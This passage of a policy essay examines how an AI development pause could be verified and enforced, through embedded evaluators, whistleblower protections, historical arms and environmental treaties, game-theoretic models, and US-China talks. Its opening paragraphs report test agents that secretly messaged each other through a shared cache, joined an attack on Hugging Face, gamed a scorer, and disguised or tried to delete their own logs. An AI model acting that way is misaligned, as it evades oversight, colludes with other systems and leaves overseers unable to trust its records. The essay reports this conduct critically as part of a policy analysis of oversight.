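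OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some found traces of other agents there. They began leaving messages by creating directories in the store's cache. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had found a way to generate the flags within hours, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they researched ways to fake or delete their own records. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on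 a small scale. An inspector who relies on logs to verify a pause would have to consider that the agents may have altered them.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, excluding earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent another attack. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later described these agents' output as often wrong or overconfident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

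The investigators gained more access over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice. After they complained in a draft that the data were incomplete, it supplied a fuller set of transcripts for the last visit. When evaluators can publish what they were unable to check, the company has a reason to let them check more.

METR published the Hugging Face investigation 44 days after the period it covered, and the *Frontier Risk Report* 64 days after its assessment window closed. Those delays are short for research but long for warning of a breach, because a party secretly breaking a shared pause would get further ahead every day. An evaluator policing the pause would need permission to send the other parties a short breach notice immediately and negotiate redactions later.

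### What a bank supervisor can do

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, finds the comparison weak. These supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases the authorities can close it. Embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill told CNBC that they look much like an internal compliance department if the company also chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions (via 凤凰网).

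Ziegler confirms that evaluators can't veto a release, but he says they can force a company to make an informed decision first. That may achieve little, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts.

For rivals, though, an evaluator has one advantage over a bank examiner. Examiners usually keep their findings confidential, partly because news of a weak bank could start a run on it, whereas METR can publish. If rivals would resume racing once they learned of a breach, as in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, reliable information can partly substitute for an order. The public benefits less from this arrangement than the companies do, because if an evaluator exposes a breach and every developer responds by racing, as the agreement intends, everyone is in more danger. Only someone with the power to stop the forbidden training run can prevent that.

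Legal power would not be enough either. Hill notes that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies. A law that made embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei proposed in November, would have the same problems.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

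METR and Transluce are largely free of the dependence on developers' money that critics often worry about in evaluators. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. In August, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce is also working unpaid, though OpenAI covers computing and office space. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks like contract work.

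Dependence on access is harder to avoid than dependence on payment. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while drafting their report, they were aware it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgment calls about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation has to consider how its report might affect the next one, even if it charges nothing.

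OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It is sensible to screen anyone who will see secret models for security risks and conflicts of interest, but the power to approve participants also lets a company refuse an inconvenient investigator. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. In October METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

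These measures reveal a company's control over its evaluator but don't remove it. Anthropic's June 2026 framework includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. A company that picks its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Suppose five qualified evaluators would detect a certain breach with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%. A developer planning to cheat would pick the one with a 30% chance of catching it. If an agency assigned evaluators at random, the average chance of detection would be 66%. For a breach worth $5 billion, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from about $16.7 billion to $7.6 billion. Ratings could help the agency exclude the weakest evaluator, provided someone learned afterwards which breaches it had missed.

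However, there may not be enough evaluators to assign. Anthropic has six people from METR, Apollo is sending six to OpenAI, and METR is working at both companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable business model (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026, a repost of a CNBC article). A compulsory levy of 0.1% of revenue could provide one, and would raise $47 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on the revenue it reported in May. An agency could distribute the money so that evaluators didn't have to please the companies they evaluate.

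Giving a few small organisations so much access also creates a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An attacker who broke into an evaluator with staff working inside several developers might get secrets from all of them.

### Employees who see the breach first

A handful of evaluators cannot watch everything, but the employees who carry out a secret training run can report it. Suppose 50 employees know about a run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, this falls to 39%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to know, it is 18%, even with each person's chance still at 2%.

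Employees have exposed a broken commitment before. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing people familiar with its work. The same month, Vox revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

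A dispute in October 2026 concerned staff contact with evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Companies need to stop leaks of model secrets, but according to Formosa Deportiva, Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. He later wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

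The terms of Apollo's assessment make it harder for OpenAI employees to warn the assessors privately. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

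The law protects only some of these disclosures. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside the safety teams may not qualify, and the act does not protect disclosures to journalists or rivals. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also covers some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act.

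Breaking a private agreement to pause might not violate any of these laws, and an employee who revealed the breach could then be in legal trouble for disclosing trade secrets. Anthropic's stock market listing in November helps a little, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or a federal agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A company that told investors it had paused training while it secretly continued could fall under those rules.

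Developers could close more of the gap when they write the agreement. If each included its commitment to pause in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking the pause would violate the act, and safety staff could report the violation with legal protection. The agreement could also release every employee from confidentiality when speaking to the evaluator about a suspected breach. The evaluator could then warn the other parties without naming its source.

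## Agreements between governments

Nobody can sue a government for breaking a treaty the way one company can sue another for breaking a contract. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. An agreement between the two countries therefore lasts only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

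Four earlier agreements show what can keep that true, and what can end it.

| Agreement | What it limited | How others could see a breach | What tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The largest warships of five navies | Naval attachés, spies and the sheer size of the ships | Japan gave notice in 1934 and left two years later |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | All American, British and Soviet tests | Air samples and seismometers | The Soviet Union resumed with two days' warning |
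| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Factories in China secretly made a banned chemical |

### Limits that rivals could see

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The five navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new ones for ten years.

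The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. Each government also gained from it. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage because he expected American industry to leave Japan much further behind in an unlimited race.

The Washington Naval Treaty shifted competition to the ships it limited less. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built more of them, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the size cap. A limit on the largest AI training runs would encourage a similar shift to smaller runs and better algorithms.

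The treaty ended because the many Japanese officers who resented the lower ratio gained influence in the early 1930s. Japan had to give two years' notice, which gave its rivals time to prepare. Britain and the United States started new battleships in 1937. Japan began the *Yamato* the same year and hid its size. The ship was over 60,000 tons, far above the old limit of 35,000.

The nuclear test moratorium had no notice period because it was not a treaty. The United States and Britain each declared that they would stop testing from 31 October 1958 while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too. Aircraft could pick up debris from explosions in the atmosphere, but underground tests were harder to detect. Experts from both sides estimated that it would take at least 160 monitoring stations on land to identify explosions of about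 five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built that network. The parties also never agreed on exactly what counted as a test, and American scientists carried out dozens of tiny nuclear experiments that their government did not count as tests.

The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted almost three years, helped by public fear of fallout and both sides' interest in a treaty. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States detected the test at once and carried out an underground test within two weeks, but it had not stayed ready for a large series of atmospheric tests and could not start one until April 1962. Detecting the first test quickly was of limited use because the United States had missed the Soviet preparations and was slow to respond fully. An AI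 pause would have the same weakness if inspectors looked only for training runs and ignored preparations for them.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they still could not agree on how to check for them.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted such weak terms partly because President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969 and the country relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.

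The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, so its laboratories and fermentation tanks had an innocent explanation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who doubted this could not disprove it. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect, and Russia faced no formal penalty.

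Much AI research resembles biological weapons research more than battleship building, because the same experiment can improve a product or help to build a forbidden system, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. A large staff doesn't guarantee a whistleblower either. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its scientists had nowhere safe to report what they knew, and it remained largely hidden for over a decade.

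### Paying countries to join

The Montreal Protocol first committed its members to halving their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The members later agreed to phase them out. Like an assurance contract, the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries representing two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later stopped exporting to them. This made staying out less profitable, especially as more countries joined. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' additional costs, with a first budget of $160 million that would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United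 Nations joined.

Some producers violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The agreement survived even though the cheating took about six years to detect, because secret CFC production brings in some money but cannot give a country a decisive lead over its rivals.

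The Montreal Protocol was an easier case than AI in other ways too. Few companies made the chemicals it restricted, those companies soon had substitutes, and the United States stood to gain from cutting its own use even if many other countries didn't. AI negotiators could still copy the treaty's combination of a penalty for staying out and a reward for joining.

### From narrow bans to a full pause

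The third step in Amodei's September essay is cooperation between governments, including China's. He arranges the possible agreements as a ladder, with a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI at the bottom, a speed limit on systems that improve themselves higher up, and a full pause at the top.

Governments give up more when they agree to limit the speed of AI development than when they ban a particular use, and more still when they agree to a full pause. A government that promises not to use AI to make biological weapons gives up little that it wants, so it has little temptation to cheat, and its rival is not in great danger if it does. A speed limit restricts the race itself, but a country that breaks it slightly gains only a small lead. Under a full pause, each side risks the other resuming development and pulling far ahead. Starting with the least demanding agreement also lets two suspicious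 governments learn whether the other keeps its word before more depends on it.

Agreements that require less sacrifice can be harder to verify. It is easier to confirm that a data centre has shut down than that the AI inside it is improving slowly enough. Misuse of an existing model may be even harder to detect. A government could accept a limit on the speed of AI progress because the sacrifice is modest, then find that nobody can measure that speed. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait is a more practical version of the limit because inspectors could check it against dates and records of use.

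*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence until people can develop it safely, and a staged plan for reaching that point. The proposal acknowledges that governments will not adopt it soon.

Any agreement that slows the United States and China equally preserves the American lead. China would then be in Japan's position under the naval treaty, with a smaller share and a growing reason to leave. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as chips or a share of the benefits from advanced systems.

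In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development and pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had strict on-site inspections and led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, also complaining that China had never been bound by its limits.

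### When a moratorium serves both countries

Whether a state would want a full pause depends on how it weighs the danger against the prize. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The model uses these quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint affects who wins.
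- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both states suffer it.
- s is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner brings a 15% risk of catastrophe.

If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. With σ at 0.1, a state that races alone raises its chance to 82%, but it may win with an unsafe system. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state does best by pausing alongside a rival that pauses if:

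C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

It does best by pausing even if the rival races when:

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

If the states are equal, racing is the only stable outcome below the first cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, they face a trust dilemma. Above the second, each would pause even if it didn't trust the other. The table lists the cutoffs calculated from these formulas.

| Assumptions for two equal states | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | Each pauses regardless if C is at least |
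|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 5% risk from racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% risk from racing | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the first row, a joint pause is stable if the gap between losing the race and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. A government that takes the possibility of extinction seriously would probably meet that threshold. Few governments would reach a ratio of 8.9, so governments would still need some assurance about each other.

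In the last row, a more dangerous race makes it harder to pause alone. This odd-looking result arises because the model uses the same number for the risk of racing and the speed a racer gains, so a state that takes a 30% risk becomes very likely to beat a careful rival. Real safety measures don't all trade off against speed at one fixed rate, so that column is less reliable than the first.

The result also changes when one state has a lead. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and the other values are as in the table's first row, so that the leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. The follower now joins a pause only if C is at least 3.6, more than twice the threshold for equal states, because it expects to lose a careful race. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best by pausing even though the follower races. The leader's chance of winning falls to 62%, but the risk of catastrophe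 falls from 15% to under 6%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion" because the follower exploits the leader's caution.

These results depend on assumptions that favour a pause. In the model, a state that pauses faces no risk, and the pause eventually ends with somebody winning safely. Under a permanent ban, nobody would win the prize. The 15% figure comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes. Those surveys don't isolate the risk that racing adds, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about them.

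They also argue that concern about losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Since C stands for what a country's leaders believe, a change of president can cancel the effect that years of growing concern among researchers had on it.

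### Inspections, chips and sanctions

Inspections are one way for governments to make cheating less attractive, but a state can turn inspectors away. An agreement should therefore treat a refusal as a breach if it lasts beyond a short deadline. Otherwise, a cheating government could gain months by arguing over access.

Chip export controls can slow a country that stays outside an agreement. They can also act as a penalty, but only if the country can avoid them by complying. In the two-developer table, losing access to chips might reduce China's payoff by 2.5. If China loses access whatever it does, its payoff falls from 5 to 2.5 for racing and from 3 to 0.5 for holding back, so racing is still better. If it loses access only by racing, holding back is better, with a payoff of 3 compared with 2.5.

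American controls do not currently offer China more chips in exchange for limiting its AI development. The Commerce Department announced its licensing rule for overseas data centres three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the rule contains no such offer. It covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

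The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. American officials allow China to buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. He thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the United States can use chips as a bargaining tool for some time, but not indefinitely.

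Broader sanctions would hurt both the United States and China. American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, and the US government already complains that China has not kept its promise to ease their supply. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A government that expects retaliation may hesitate to impose sanctions over an ambiguous breach.

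### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter rivals from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the great powers.

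In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, a state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly interfere with the training run, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply more openly, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance, place large data centres away from cities, and use inspections to avoid attacks based on mistaken fears. A state could make this threat without an agreement, or use it to enforce one.

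In the two-developer table, suppose sabotage cuts a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 1. A 50% chance of sabotage then lowers its expected payoff to 3, which is no more than it would get by holding back. If the threat is believable, that is enough to deter the developer from racing.

However, an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war, which makes the threat harder to believe. Suppose the saboteur values war at −100, doing nothing and being overtaken by its rival at 0, and a successful attack without war at 1. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 1%. If the saboteur instead values being overtaken at −20, it will accept a chance of war of up to about 21%. The more a state fears being overtaken, the more believable its threat becomes, and the greater the risk of war it will accept.

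It is also unclear what should trigger an attack on a rival's data centres. Unlike a missile launch, a bid for dominance may look the same from outside as an ordinary training run, which uses the same chips. A state that fears its rival will soon hide or fortify its data centres has a reason to strike early. A false alarm or an unrelated fault could also lead a government to retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

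Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war. Supporters of sabotage can point to it, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and replaced the machines. Two nuclear powers that sabotaged each other's most valuable industry for years would run a much larger risk.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American team consisted of technical experts, while China's included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

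At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one of its aims would be to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments can support that aim without slowing their own AI development.

The first exchange had just taken place when Xi visited Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Trump nonetheless said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026). The next day the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed this in almost the same words (*U.S.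 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. A speech published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily misread cyber incidents involving AI as deliberate escalation. But two months after the channel was announced, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

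Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before such a channel could work, each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Even a working channel would carry only what a government knew and chose to share, so it could not reveal a secret training run.

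Bessent expected the November talks to cover testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could later help the US and China agree on what should trigger a slowdown.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi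 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander who approved hundreds of AI-selected targets at once might satisfy the agreement.

Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. This was a clear change from September, but the same week he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so it is hard to tell how much he would accept.

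By early December, neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced a limit on training, capabilities or the speed of development. The two countries were still at or below Amodei's lowest rung. Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain will take over the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to adopt a "compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report. Smaller powers could help with inspections or trade rules, but the compact would need American and Chinese support to restrain the leading developers.

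### If China stays outside

The usual argument against American restraint is that China would continue and take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that the race can't slow down because well-resourced laboratories in several countries would all have to agree. Bessent says a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it would be strongly tempted to exploit an American pause.

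This is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a short pause. If the American lead is six to 12 months, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it, even if Chinese developers continue at full speed. They may slow down too, since in Gan's model a follower slows once it has fewer of the leader's ideas to copy. The argument is also no reason to avoid improvements in security or testing that cause no delay.

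When American companies race to build better AI, they can help China too. TAG24 reports that in the spring, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" attempts to steal American technology. If those entities can steal a new model soon after an American company trains it, going faster gives China a better model and the United States little extra lead. The United States could end up further ahead if its companies slowed down and used the time to protect their models from theft.

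China is also less certain to refuse a verified pause than the argument implies. It joined the Montreal Protocol after the terms changed, and the United States has not publicly offered it such a pause. Still, an offer might fail. One Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps such as exchanges on safety testing. The model by Roussel and colleagues also suggests that the country behind will stop only if it fears a loss of control more than the leader does.

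The United States could test whether China would agree to limits on AI development without first stopping its own. It could publish an offer, conditional on China accepting matching terms, that lists the limits it would accept, the inspections it would allow on its own territory and the chip restrictions it would lift. American developers could continue their work until China accepted.
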